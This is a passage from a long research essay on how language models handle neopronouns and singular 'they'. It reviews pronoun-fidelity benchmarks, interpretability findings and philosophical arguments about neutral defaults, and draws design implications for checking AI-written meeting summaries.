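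FLAN-T5, a general language model that takes written instructions, showed no large gap on average between the four pronouns. But averages can hide differences between sentences. Gautam and colleagues also counted how often a model resolved the same sentence correctly with all four pronouns, and the best FLAN-T5 model did so for only 55.3% of sentences.

How much a coreference failure matters probably depends on the error. A program that ignores "xe" may still link a wrong "he" to Kai, who uses "xe", so the checker could catch the most likely mistake about Kai. It would miss a summary that wrongly calls Carla "xe". A checker that compares a summary with its source would also find no pronouns for Kai in the source.

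*PronounFlow* (2023) offers a workaround by replacing the neopronouns before running the coreference program. In its example, Stanford's coreference program could not identify whom the neopronouns referred to until the software had replaced them. A checker could make the replacements in a temporary copy and apply the resulting links to the original text. The replacements would need care, since changing "xe" to "he" in a sentence about Kai and Paul could create a new ambiguity.

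A prompted checker depends on what its model has learned about the pronoun. The results from Tang and colleagues suggest that a good model can probably follow a profile that lists all the forms, but those results come from filling gaps, which is a different task from judging a finished text. Claude 4 Sonnet's treatment of Sophia suggests that a model may "correct" pronouns to fit a name. A checker using such a model could flag text that matches the profile, and an editor using the same model could then replace the right pronoun with a wrong one. A model may also fail to recognise the word as a pronoun. DeepSeek R1 produced a long passage on whether "vi" in a maths problem was a person, a pronoun or a typing error, though the test was partly at fault because the automatic replacement had left the name "jack" in the previous sentence.

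Replacing a wrong pronoun with "xe" should be somewhat easier than replacing it with "they", because the verb stays singular, so "she is" becomes "xe is". The program still has to choose between "xem" and "xyr" when it replaces "her". Ovalle and colleagues automated this choice with a part-of-speech tagger when they made their training data, but they did not report how often it was right.

A rule that turns every pronoun into "they" overrides Kai's "xe" just as it overrides Carla's "she". A neutral default in the stricter sense would keep "xe" if the software recognises it as evidence of Kai's pronouns. If the model cannot produce the forms of "xe" reliably, repeating Kai's name avoids a wrong pronoun, but it also avoids "xe", as some models already do.

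Some people use both "xe" and "they", but *MISGENDERED* gives each person exactly one set. *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which each person has a distribution over pronouns that can gain new ones at any time. A gender profile could likewise list every set a person accepts and how often they want each one. The checker would then accept "they" for a colleague who lists both "xe" and "they", but flag it for Kai.

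## Texts about several people with different pronouns

A profile for Kai helps only if the software can tell which words refer to Kai. Most of the tests described so far involve only one person, but a meeting summary may mention Robin, Carla and Kai in the same paragraph. The model then has to match each person with the right pronouns, and in published experiments models often used one person's pronouns for another.

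This invented text shows the problem with two people:

> The technician was tired because they had worked all night. The customer was cheerful because she had just come back from holiday. The technician said that ___ had fixed the boiler.

The first sentence uses "they" for the technician, so the blank should contain "they". In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) named this task pronoun fidelity, which means reusing the pronoun the text has already given for a person. The sentence about the customer is a distractor, which doesn't affect the answer but puts another pronoun between the technician's introduction and the blank.

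| Answer | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| they | The model connected the technician with the pronoun in the first sentence |
| she | The model repeated the latest pronoun, which belongs to the customer |
| he | The model followed a stereotype about technicians |

### The RUFF dataset

RUFF, the dataset that Gautam and colleagues built to measure pronoun fidelity, contains over 5 million short English texts of this kind. They cover 60 pairs of people, such as an accountant and a taxpayer. Each text introduces the first person with "he", "she", "they" or "xe". Up to five sentences about the second person follow, always with a different pronoun. The last sentence returns to the first person and has a blank for the pronoun. The context makes clear whose pronoun belongs there. For example, if the sentence mentions charges for preparing tax returns, the pronoun must be the accountant's, because taxpayers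 don't charge for that.

People find this easy. One of the researchers and another annotator each filled in 600 blanks with 99.8% accuracy, or about one mistake each.

The researchers tested 37 models from nine families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They evaluated most of the models with a probability-based test, which may not predict what a model writes freely. With four pronouns to choose from, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

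When the text mentioned only one person, every model did better than guessing, and the best was right 95% of the time. Accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she", and lower still for "they" and "xe". Adding one sentence about a second person reduced accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

Decoder-only models, which include most of today's chatbots, process text from left to right, and they became steadily less accurate with each extra distractor sentence. Encoder-only models, which developers mostly use to classify text, process the words on both sides of the blank at once. Their accuracy fell after the first distractor and then partly recovered. With five distractors, Llama 2 70B was right 37% of the time, while MosaicBERT, an encoder-only model about 500 times smaller, was right 87% of the time.

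To learn why models failed, the researchers also recorded which pronoun each model preferred when it saw only the last sentence, which was usually "he". When this preference differed from the distractor's pronoun, 74% to 93% of errors used one of those two pronouns. Repeating the distractor's pronoun was the main error for most models. In decoder-only models, this error's share rose to almost 85% as the number of distractors increased.

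RUFF is easier than real text. The first pronoun is always the correct answer, in exactly the form the blank needs, so a program that copied it would score 100%. Some test sentences also contain helpful associations, such as "mop" in a sentence about a janitor. This makes the models' low scores more striking, but a high score on RUFF would not show that a model could use pronouns correctly in a real summary.

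### Models that reason before they answer

Accuracy fell when Gautam and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to FLAN-T5-XXL's prompt to get it to work out who uses which pronoun before answering. The model often gave an answer in its reasoning without listing the people and their pronouns, and sometimes gave a different answer at the end.

Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026), by RUFF's lead author, tests some of these. It compares six open Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, with versions that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1 (a method called distillation). Most of the training examples were about maths, code and logic.

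The study used six sets of test items:

- Three test coreference resolution.
- Three test pronoun fidelity. They are a sample of 3,300 items from the 2023 benchmark *MISGENDERED*, 2,160 RUFF texts with no distractor, and 2,160 RUFF texts with one.

Gautam gave each item to all 12 models with five prompts, which produced 847,200 answers. A program scored the answers, and two people checked a sample of 720.

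Distillation improved accuracy on all six sets when the models' results were combined, with an average relative gain of 31%. The models were still only "just above random performance" on the harder sets, including RUFF with one distractor. Random performance here means choosing at random between the two pronouns in the text, which would be right about half the time. This baseline is higher than the one in the original RUFF study.

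It is unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning. Five of the six original models had no training in following instructions, so they often gave an incomplete answer or filled the blank with a word like "the". Distillation largely fixed this. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, could already follow instructions, and distillation made it worse on *MISGENDERED* and on RUFF without distractors. Gautam also compared several versions of the Qwen models and found that ordinary instruction training improved pronoun fidelity more than distillation did.

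A model's reasoning can contain misgendering. One item stated that Keith's pronouns were co/co/cos/coself. The model reasoned that "co" probably meant a couple of people and called Keith "he" throughout, but still answered correctly. If a product shows the model's reasoning to users, a checker that reads only the final answer will miss errors like these.

### Results for newer models

The distilled models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. There appear to be no published RUFF results for any model released in 2026 or for the large commercial reasoning models, so Gautam's result may not apply to current products.

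Current models can usually tell whether "they" in a Reddit comment refers to one person or several. In Hartmann's test of this, Gemini 3 Pro was right 93.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 91.7%, only slightly behind Kimi K3. A model that can do this would probably do much better on RUFF than the distilled models did, although RUFF requires the model to choose a pronoun itself rather than understand one that someone else has chosen.

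The most recent RUFF results come from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (June 2026), which tested ten open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. The models chose only among "he", "she" and "they", so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models. The last three columns show accuracy with one distractor, broken down by the correct pronoun.

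| Model | No distractor | One distractor | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 51.2 | 33.3 | 24.4 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 33.3 | 62.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.6 | 46.0 | 98.8 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.6 | 80.4 | 88.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.2 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 |

All ten models did worse with a distractor, by an average of about 20 points. Larger size did not prevent the drop, since Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 40 points and scored far below the much smaller Gemma 2 9B.

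Models with similar average accuracy can also make opposite errors, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss. With one distractor, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B were both right about half the time. Llama was nearly always right when the answer was "they" and usually wrong otherwise, which suggests that it used "they" for almost everyone. It would probably use the right pronoun for Robin but degender Carla. OLMo was nearly always right for "he" and almost never for "they", so it would probably misgender Robin.

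### German, where the noun also shows gender

German might be expected to make the task easier, because the article and noun usually show a person's gender as well. *GRUFF* (May 2026) describes a German version of RUFF with over seven million texts. It has four ways of writing each noun, and each has its own pronoun:

| Form | "The vet" | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der Tierarzt | er |
| Feminine | die Tierärztin | sie |
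| De-e system, a newer neutral form | de Tierarzte | en |
| Gender asterisk | dier Tierarzt\*in | xier |

The researchers tested seven models, four encoder-only and three decoder-only, by comparing the probabilities of the four pronouns. Three German speakers filled in 600 of the blanks without a mistake.

The first experiment left out the introduction, so the models could infer the pronoun only from the noun. They almost always chose *er* after a masculine noun and *sie* after a feminine one. They almost never chose *en* or *xier* after the two neutral forms, although the researchers accepted either. The models could reuse a neopronoun once an earlier sentence had used it for the person. A developer therefore can't rely on a neutral noun to get a neutral pronoun in German, and has to state the pronoun in the text or the prompt.

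Distractors sharply reduced accuracy for all four pronouns. This is surprising for *er* and *sie*, because the last sentence repeats the noun. A model that had just read "die Tierärztin" could choose *sie* without relying on the introduction. Without a distractor, the model almost always followed this grammatical rule, but one sentence about a pet owner who uses *xier* could be enough to make it break the rule.

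In most errors, the model again repeated the other person's pronoun. These made up 57% to 85% of the errors in decoder-only models and 79% to 95% in encoder-only models, depending on the model and the number of distractors.

Accuracy averaged over texts with zero to five distractors was 66.5% for *er*, 63.2% for *sie*, 66.7% for *xier* and 23.5% for *en*. The first three do not differ significantly, while English models did better with "he" than with "she". The researchers suggest that the extra gender marking in German evens out the difference. They also conclude that German makes models more robust to distractors, but this is less certain because they did not run the same models on the English texts.

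The study did not cover chat or reasoning models. It also left out some common practices, such as using the pronoun *dey* or no pronoun at all. A low score for *en* therefore does not show how a model would treat a nonbinary person who prefers something else.

### Three mechanisms inside the model

Counting errors shows which pronoun a model used, but not how the model arrived at it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* looks in the models' internal activity for three mechanisms that would each produce a different answer about the technician. Binding the person to the stated pronoun would give "they", repeating the most recent pronoun (recency) would give "she", and following a stereotype would give "he".

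To test whether a mechanism exists, the researchers transferred part of the model's activity from one text to another. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Information about a pronoun is usually spread across many of these numbers, so instead of swapping a single number, the researchers looked for a subspace, a set of directions that together carry the information.

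Here is how a test of binding works with the technician:

1. The model reads the base text, in which the technician uses "they" and the customer uses "she".
2. It also reads a source text, in which the technician uses "he" and there is no customer.
3. A training procedure finds a rotation of the list of numbers that gathers the information about binding into a limited set of positions. It also learns how many positions to include.
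4. The researchers copy those positions from the source text into the base text, reverse the rotation and let the model finish.
5. If the model now answers "he", the swap has had the effect that binding predicts.

With one source text, the swap can be written as:

h′ = R⁻¹(m × Rh_source + (1 − m) × Rh_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the lists of numbers for the two texts, R is the rotation, and m is 1 at the positions to swap and 0 elsewhere.

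The example is flawed because "he" is also the stereotypical pronoun for a technician. Some overlap like this is unavoidable with only three pronouns, so the researchers made three sets of 14,400 examples, each designed to separate one mechanism from the other two.

They ran the full procedure on six models and found a subspace for every mechanism. At the best layer, between 60% and 100% of the swaps produced the predicted answer. The recency subspace was clearly separate, but the binding and stereotype subspaces overlapped, perhaps because both mechanisms connect a pronoun with the word "technician" and differ only in where the connection comes from.

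The researchers then asked how the mechanisms combine. They gave each one a weight and used the weights to predict how likely the model was to choose each pronoun. For the invented text, the calculation is simple:

- score for "they" = weight of binding
- score for "she" = weight of recency for "she"
- score for "he" = weight of stereotype for "he"

A higher score means a higher predicted probability. If two mechanisms point to the same pronoun, their weights add up.

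According to the paper, this combination explains 91% to 99.5% of the behaviour of all ten models. These percentages measure how similar the predicted probabilities are to the actual ones, not the share of answers predicted correctly. They can be high even when the prediction favours the wrong pronoun. If a model gives "they" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, and the prediction is the reverse, the similarity is still about 97%. Binding alone scored at least 86% in nine of the ten models. The actual probabilities also came from runs in which the researchers had transferred activity between texts, not from ordinary answers.

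Recency and stereotype can't be the main causes of ordinary answers in every model, although the researchers conclude that they are and that binding adds little. When the technician uses "they" and the customer uses "she", recency gives the wrong answer. Stereotype does too in Qwen2.5 72B, which ranked "he" or "she" above "they" for every occupation when it had no context. Yet with one distractor, this model was right 83.5% of the time when the answer was "they", so something like binding must have produced those answers.

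A further experiment suggests that the mechanisms compete. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off a single head that copied recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test texts. Apparently the model had the information it needed, but the copied pronoun overrode it. The effect varied greatly between models. In OLMo 2 1B, switching off 72 such heads lowered accuracy from 80% to 44%, so developers can't use this as a general fix.

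The study left out neopronouns because most consist of several tokens, which makes the swapping procedure harder to use. It therefore can't show whether a model handles Kai's "xe" the same way.

### When one person's pronoun affects a stranger's

Another person's pronoun can also influence what a model assumes about someone whose gender is unknown. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, using sentences about pairs of people such as a mechanic and a customer. The models had to choose "he" or "she" for the mechanic, whose gender the text never stated. In some versions, the preceding sentence used "her" or "his" for the customer.

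The customer's gender provides no information about the mechanic's gender, but it became the best predictor of the models' choices. Those choices tended to follow stereotypes about the role without the extra sentence, but adding it weakened or eliminated that correlation.

Simple repetition does not fully explain this. Kumar and colleagues used a statistical method that accounts for any overall shift towards one pronoun, such as a tendency to copy the last one. Even with that shift accounted for, the other person's pronoun still affected the choice in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model.

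A summary could therefore call the supplier's engineer "he" or "she" partly because of who spoke just before. Testing a model on sentences about one engineer at a time could give a misleading picture of the gender assumptions it makes when summarizing meetings. The experiment doesn't show how well a neutral default would work because the models could not choose "they".

### Checking summaries about several people

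A checker has to keep track of who is who, just like the model that wrote the text. If the checker is the same model or a similar one, it may miss the errors that the writing model tends to make. This is an inference from the experiments above, as no study appears to have tested it for misgendering.

Suppose Robin promises in a meeting to send Carla the budget, and the model writes this:

> Robin presented the draft budget and said they would finish it by Friday. Carla asked for a copy because she was meeting the client. Robin said she would send it that evening.

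The last "she" misgenders Robin, but it fits Carla's profile. A checker could easily decide that it refers to Carla and pass the summary. Readers could make the same mistake and expect Carla to send the copy. When a model repeats another person's pronoun, the wrong pronoun always fits someone else in the text, which makes this common error one of the hardest to catch. The checker needs the transcript as well as the profiles, because the summary alone doesn't show who "she" refers to.

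There is some evidence that checking is easier than writing. In Gautam's study, models were about 20 percentage points more accurate at coreference resolution than at pronoun fidelity. Gautam suggests that fidelity is harder because the model has to connect each person with a pronoun, work out whom the blank refers to, and then produce the right form. A checker with a profile can skip some of these steps. But the two tasks used different texts, and two of the three coreference sets contained only "he" and "she", so the gap may be smaller for people like Robin and Kai.

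A model from another company may still make the same errors, since the researchers found recency and stereotype subspaces in six models from four developers. A different type of program might work better. Encoder-only models coped better with distractors in RUFF, although nobody has tested them as checkers of finished summaries. Hartmann also reports that specialised coreference systems clearly beat those built on large language models in a 2025 competition. However, coreference errors were a major problem for the checker in *MISGENDERMENDER*, and some specialised systems do badly with "they" and "xe".

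A developer could also hide the pronouns from the checker. The software would replace each pronoun in the summary with a blank, give the model the transcript, and ask who the blank refers to. It would then compare the original pronoun with that person's profile. In the example, the model would match the blank in "Robin said ___ would send it" to Robin, because the transcript shows who made the promise, and "she" could no longer bias the answer towards Carla. This method is also untested.

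Giving the writer the attendance list may prevent some errors. Gautam and colleagues suggest having models explicitly track which pronouns belong to whom. RUFF texts reveal a person's pronoun only in passing, and a clear list might be easier to follow. The tests with declared pronouns, including the 2025 update by Tang and colleagues, cover only one person per item, so they don't show whether a list still works when a text mentions several of the people on it.

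A fairly small experiment could show whether models miss more pronoun errors in their own texts than in those of other models. Researchers could have several models summarise the same meetings, label the wrong pronouns by hand, and have every model check every summary. If models did miss more of their own errors, developers would have a good reason to use a different model for checking. The researchers should also record whether each wrong pronoun fits someone else in the text, since a checker that catches "he" for Robin may still miss "she" for Robin when the sentence before mentions Carla.

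## Objections to neutral wording as the default

A checker that matches every pronoun to the right person still needs a rule for people whose pronouns nobody has given, such as the supplier's engineer. The usual fallback is the person's name or singular "they". Critics object that neutral wording can make women less visible and can deny people, especially transgender people, the gendered words they want. Some philosophers argue instead that English speakers should eventually use "they" for everyone.

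### Female animals in generated stories

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to finish a story about a talking animal. In the opening line, the animal said it had to go somewhere, and nothing indicated its gender. The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the randomness of the models' output. They ran each combination 50 times, which produced 23,800 stories.

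The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. Another 38.2% used a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it", and 19% used no pronoun. Singular "they" appeared in only two stories, and in one of them the word apparently referred to a human side character.

For comparison, the researchers used a survey by The Pudding (2025), a data journalism site, in which 1,327 people completed almost the same story. The table gives percentages. The last column is the feminine share of the characters who had a gender.

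| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| All six models | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 5 |
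| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality hides a bias toward male characters and makes it worse. A model that avoids gender in most stories can look fair even when almost all of its gendered characters are male. They want developers to distribute genders more evenly among invented characters.

The bias is clear, but the evidence that neutral wording causes it is weak. If neutral wording were the cause, the most neutral models should have the lowest shares of female characters. But OLMo 3, the most neutral model, had the second-highest share, and GPT-5.1, the least neutral, had a lower share than OLMo 3. Six models are too few to establish a pattern either way.

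The paper states that models were six times less likely than people to create a female character, but this compares model stories set in all four places with a survey that used only the river. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the animals were masculine and 2.8% feminine, so the models wrote fewer male characters than people did and far fewer female ones. If neutral wording had replaced both in equal proportion, about 9% of the animals would still have been female. Either the models had a stronger masculine bias to begin with, or neutral wording replaced female characters more often. The results for cats give some support to the second explanation. People made cats female more often than any other animal, and the models used neutral wording or no pronoun for 89% of cats, compared with 53% in the survey.

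GeekWire reported that safeguards against bias had erased the female characters, but the researchers only speculate about this. They had chosen animals partly because they expected that developers had not built safeguards for stories about them. A model could also learn to call an animal "it" from ordinary English, without any special training.

Nobody proposes "it" as a neutral default for people, most of whom would find the word insulting, and the models in the study hardly ever used "they". The study also has no stories about human characters for comparison, so it can't show how a neutral default affects text about people.

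Readers may still imagine a person's gender when the text leaves it out. Publishers Weekly describes a 1987 study in which mothers reading aloud referred to ungendered animals as male 95% of the time. Readers may similarly picture the supplier's engineer as a man, even if the summary uses "they". Some evidence suggests that neutral pronouns reduce this tendency. *How Much Gender is Too Much Gender?*, by the philosophers Dembroff and Wodak, cites a 2019 study that found gender-neutral pronouns made men less prominent in people's minds.

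The proposed remedy would not work for a meeting summary. If a model called half of the engineers of unknown gender "she" and the other half "he", the totals would be balanced, but each pronoun would still be a guess about a real person.

### How "they" can misgender someone

Suppose Carla is a transgender woman, and a meeting summary uses "she" for the other women, "he" for the men and "they" for Carla. A reader could easily infer that Carla isn't a woman, even though no word in the summary states it.

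In an earlier paper, *He/She/They/Ze* (2018), Dembroff and Wodak explain this as an implicature, something a listener infers from a speaker's choice of words. English speakers normally use "she" for a woman, so when they use "they" for a particular woman, listeners look for a reason. Dembroff and Wodak quote the writer Julia Serano, who objects to neutral pronouns on these grounds. Serano goes by "she" and reports that people seem to use "ze" only for transgender people. She calls this "third-gendering" because it treats a transgender woman as neither a woman nor a man.

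The same thing can happen without any pronouns. In *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*, Saguy, Williams and colleagues describe an airport security officer who thanked every other passenger with "sir" or "ma'am" but said only "Thank you" to a gender-nonconforming person, who found it stigmatizing. The officer would not have singled anyone out by saying only "Thank you" to everyone.

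Degendering also affects people who are not transgender. Hernandez, in *Gender Affirmation and Loving Attention*, points out that others often treat Black women as masculine or genderless, as in claims that the tennis players Venus and Serena Williams are "really" men. Hernandez adds that disabled people report similar experiences. A woman whose womanhood has often been questioned may find "they" more hurtful than another woman would.

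A developer could test for selective degendering by giving a model a transcript with and without a line mentioning that Carla is transgender. If the model used "they" for Carla more often when the line was included, it would be treating her differently because she is transgender.

The ProText rule would miss this. Kotek and colleagues propose an exception for people who have explicitly asked for gendered pronouns, but it would not help if the transcript only shows Carla's colleagues calling her "she". A stricter policy would treat "she" in the source as evidence of Carla's pronouns and count an unexplained change to "they" as an error.

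### The argument for using "they" for everyone

If the harm comes from singling people out, using "they" for everyone might remove it. Dembroff and Wodak defend this conclusion, starting with the narrower claim that people should not use "he" or "she" for a genderqueer person, someone who does not identify exclusively as a man or a woman.

They argue for the narrower claim by analogy. In 2015 the Australian politician Mark Latham called Catherine McGregor, a transgender woman and senior military officer, "he". Dembroff and Wodak give four reasons why this was wrong:

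- It expressed disrespect for her identity.
- It implied that others could deny her things open to women, such as women's spaces and scholarships.
- It made her behaviour harder to understand, because people interpret what someone does partly through expectations about gender.
- It reinforced the beliefs behind these problems.

They argue that similar reasons apply to calling Angel Haze, a rapper who identifies as having no gender, "he" or "she". The second reason applies a little differently. Few resources exist for genderqueer people, so using the wrong pronoun implies that nobody needs to create any.

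The next step is the most disputed. If McGregor deserves respect as a woman, it might seem that others have a duty to call her "she". Dembroff and Wodak distinguish two possible duties:

- **Affirmation** is a duty to use pronouns that represent a person's gender identity.
- **Denial**, despite its name, is a duty not to use pronouns that misrepresent it.

Calling everyone "they" would violate the first duty but not the second, and Dembroff and Wodak accept only the second. They point out that calling a woman by her name or job title is fine, even though it doesn't affirm her gender. Finnish speakers do not wrong anyone by having only neutral pronouns, and English has no pronouns that affirm people's religion or nationality. They think McGregor's preference for "she" probably depends on English speakers calling other women "she".

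This shows at most that universal "they" would be permissible. Dembroff and Wodak give three arguments that it is also a duty:

1. **The alternatives are unfair or unworkable.** If men and women keep their own pronouns and everyone else shares one, only men and women have pronouns that convey their specific identity. Giving every identity its own pronoun would avoid this, but New York City alone recognised 31 gender identities, and people find new pronouns hard to learn. Even well-meaning speakers would often make mistakes.
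2. **Gendered pronouns invade privacy.** Asher, a transgender man whom most people take for a woman, hears his new academic advisor call him "she". He has to reveal that he is transgender or let a false statement stand. A gay man faces a similar choice when a colleague refers to his partner as "she".
3. **Gendered pronouns encourage harmful beliefs.** Mentioning gender in almost every sentence about a person suggests that it is always relevant. Dembroff and Wodak imagine a language with one pronoun for thin people and another for fat people, and expect that it would strengthen prejudice about weight.

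*How Much Gender is Too Much Gender?* extends the third argument with a comparison to race borrowed from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined an English in which "whe" refers to white people and "ble" to black people. Most readers would find such pronouns objectionable, and Dembroff and Wodak argue that the same reasons count against "he" and "she".

They admit that the evidence about language and beliefs is inconclusive. Children who grow up speaking Hebrew, which marks gender much more than English does, learn their own gender earlier than speakers of English or Finnish. But Turkey still has strong traditional beliefs about gender, even though Turkish has no gendered pronouns. Differences between countries can have many causes other than language.

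They also allow exceptions, and recommend not starting the change with transgender men and women, because calling a transgender woman "they" can deny her gender while most English speakers still use "he" and "she". They suggest that people begin with themselves and others who are less vulnerable, and that institutions such as academic journals adopt "they" for everyone at once.

### Gendered pronouns as recognition

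Hernandez agrees that misgendering is wrong because it denies someone's gender, but argues that affirming their gender also has moral value. Hernandez draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea of loving attention, interpreting it as seeing people on their own terms. Transgender people often have to fight for others to recognise their gender, so using "she" for a transgender woman can express this attention and resist the pressure to see her as something else. Even if there is no duty to affirm someone's gender, doing so can still be good and important.

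Hernandez then replies to each of the three arguments:

- The difficulty of learning many pronouns is a practical problem and does not make gendered pronouns immoral. People might need to learn only the pronouns of those close to them.
- The privacy argument supports neutral pronouns for people the speaker doesn't know. It does not apply to a friend whose gender the speaker knows.
- Using "she" for transgender women can itself challenge the belief that gender depends on anatomy, so removing gendered pronouns is not the only way to fight such beliefs.

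The privacy reply is incomplete because it covers only what the speaker knows. Someone who knows a colleague well can still reveal the colleague's gender to readers who don't know the colleague.

Hernandez's account of affirmation is also hard to apply to software, because a program that copies "she" from an attendance list may not be paying loving attention to anyone. But Hernandez accepts that a transgender person can feel affirmed by a stranger who uses the right word without knowing that the person is transgender, although the stranger deserves no moral credit. A program could have at least that effect, and the company that set it up could deserve some credit for respecting people's pronouns.

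Kukla and Lance's (2022) account in *Telling Gender* is easier to apply to generated text because it concerns what words do to a person's social position. They compare "I am a man" to "I bet you five dollars", which makes a bet instead of describing one. In their view, someone who says "I am a man" is mainly asking others to treat him as one, and people almost always have the right to ask this about themselves. Someone who tells a third person "Sam is a man" is asking that person to treat Sam as a man, which is presumptuous if Sam has given no indication of gender, even implicitly.

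On this view, it matters that dozens of people may read a meeting summary. Using "she" for Carla supports the position she has claimed, but calling an unknown engineer "he" assigns one the engineer may not want.

Alex Hanna and three co-authors criticise universal "they" in *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns*, a reply to an article by Saguy and Williams. They argue that deliberately avoiding gender is another form of violence against transgender and gender-nonconforming people, many of whom have fought for recognition. They also doubt that neutral pronouns reduce inequality. Bangla has no gendered pronouns, but its speakers still ask about people's gender and use gendered nouns, such as *bondhu* for a male friend and *bandhobi* for a female one.

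Saguy and colleagues, who include Dembroff and Wodak, reply that if gendered pronouns were so valuable, speakers of Bangla, which has none, should presumably introduce them. They think a transgender woman wants to be called "she" mainly because other women are, and so would lose nothing if everyone were called "they".

That reply may underestimate what gendered words mean to people. Hernandez and Crowley, in *How to Do Things with Gendered Words*, argue that philosophers have focused on how gendered language harms transgender people and neglected how transgender people use it for recognition, play and joy. If a transgender woman enjoys being called "she" for its own sake, being called "they" like everyone else would not make up for losing it.

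### Stated pronouns first

Most of these arguments are compatible with a stricter neutral default that uses stated pronouns first and neutral wording only when those pronouns are unknown. Hernandez explicitly supports neutral pronouns for people the speaker does not know. Kukla and Lance's objection to presumptuous statements also supports this default. Saguy and colleagues want "they" for everyone in the long term, but distinguish this from overriding someone who has asked for a specific pronoun. People who reject self-identification as the standard would dispute that stated pronouns should come first.

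The exceptions Dembroff and Wodak allow also support this rule in practice. They would avoid "they" for transgender men and women for now, but software usually cannot identify who is transgender, and collecting that information would be dangerous. Using everyone's stated pronouns protects Carla without that information. Hernandez's paper uses neutral pronouns for authors who are not transgender and gendered ones for those who are. If a company's software did this, anyone who knew the system could tell which employees were transgender.

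A company could still choose "they" for everyone as a house style, much as Dembroff and Wodak suggest for journals. Nobody would stand out within the summaries. But employees would forward the summaries to people who don't know the style and who see "he" and "she" in all their other emails. The style would also need exceptions for people like Carla and Kai who want their own pronouns, which would single people out again.

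### Invented characters

The rule is hard to apply to fiction because nobody can ask a fictional character which pronouns to use. The model should keep any pronouns the user has given a character. Otherwise, the rule requires neutral wording, so the model would have to use "they" or repeat the character's name until the user decided otherwise.

In fiction, a neutral default would do little to prevent false statements about gender, such as calling an unknown engineer "he" when she is a woman, because calling a new character "he" makes it true within the story. Neutral wording can also add information, because readers may conclude that a character called "they" is nonbinary. Dembroff and Wodak also treat fiction as a possible exception, giving the example of a genderqueer acting troupe that uses "he" for Hamlet.

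A developer could therefore exempt invented characters from the neutral default and apply the remedy Finkley and colleagues propose. The model would vary the gender of new characters, making some nonbinary, and the developer would check the balance over thousands of stories. The check should count main characters separately because, according to Publishers Weekly, many of the female animals in the picture books Walsh and The Pudding examined were background mothers in stories about males.

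Output validation also needs an exemption. The Nonbinary Wiki's *English neutral pronouns* describes a short story by K. A. Cook in which the narrator, Ben, tries to work out Chris's gender. Ben thinks of Chris sometimes as "he" and sometimes as "she", then changes to "ze" after realising that Chris is nonbinary. A checker set to Chris's final pronouns would flag the earlier ones, and an automatic editor would replace them, removing Ben's discovery from the story.

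The exemption should not cover real people. If a user asks for a comic story about the next team meeting, and their colleague Robin uses "they", the story should use "they" for Robin too.

### Different pronouns in different settings

People can also state different pronouns to different audiences. Hernandez discusses a transgender woman who is out to her friends but not to her coworkers. A coworker who is also a friend should affirm her gender among friends and help her keep it private at work.

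Suppose Dana is in this position and uses "she" with friends and "he" at work. A friend who is also a colleague has an AI assistant with access to private messages and work email, and asks it to tell the team that Dana will miss Friday's meeting. The assistant has several options:

| Wording | Likely result |
|---|---|
| She will miss Friday's meeting. | Outs Dana |
| They will miss Friday's meeting. | May make colleagues wonder why the pronoun has changed |
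| He will miss Friday's meeting. | Follows Dana's choice at work but does not match her gender identity |
| Dana will miss Friday's meeting. | Reveals nothing |

Using Dana's name is the best choice for a single sentence. In a longer text, avoiding pronouns could attract attention, so the assistant should probably use "he", as Dana does at work. This misgenders her by the usual definition, and a test that scored the text against her gender identity would count it as an error, but any other pronoun could expose her.

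An assistant should use the pronouns that fit the setting where people will read the text. It should not carry pronouns from private messages into work email, even if they seem more recent or more authentic. If both colleagues and private contacts will read the text, the friend should ask Dana what to write, since the software cannot determine which risk she would prefer.

Some people's pronouns vary within a single setting, so knowing the setting does not tell a speaker which pronoun to use. Dembroff and Wodak describe Paige Abendroth, whose experienced gender changed between male and female several times a day. Even close friends could not always tell when it had changed, so they could not reliably choose between "he" and "she". Dembroff and Wodak think that using "they" would avoid mistakes but would also suggest that Paige was never like other women or other men.

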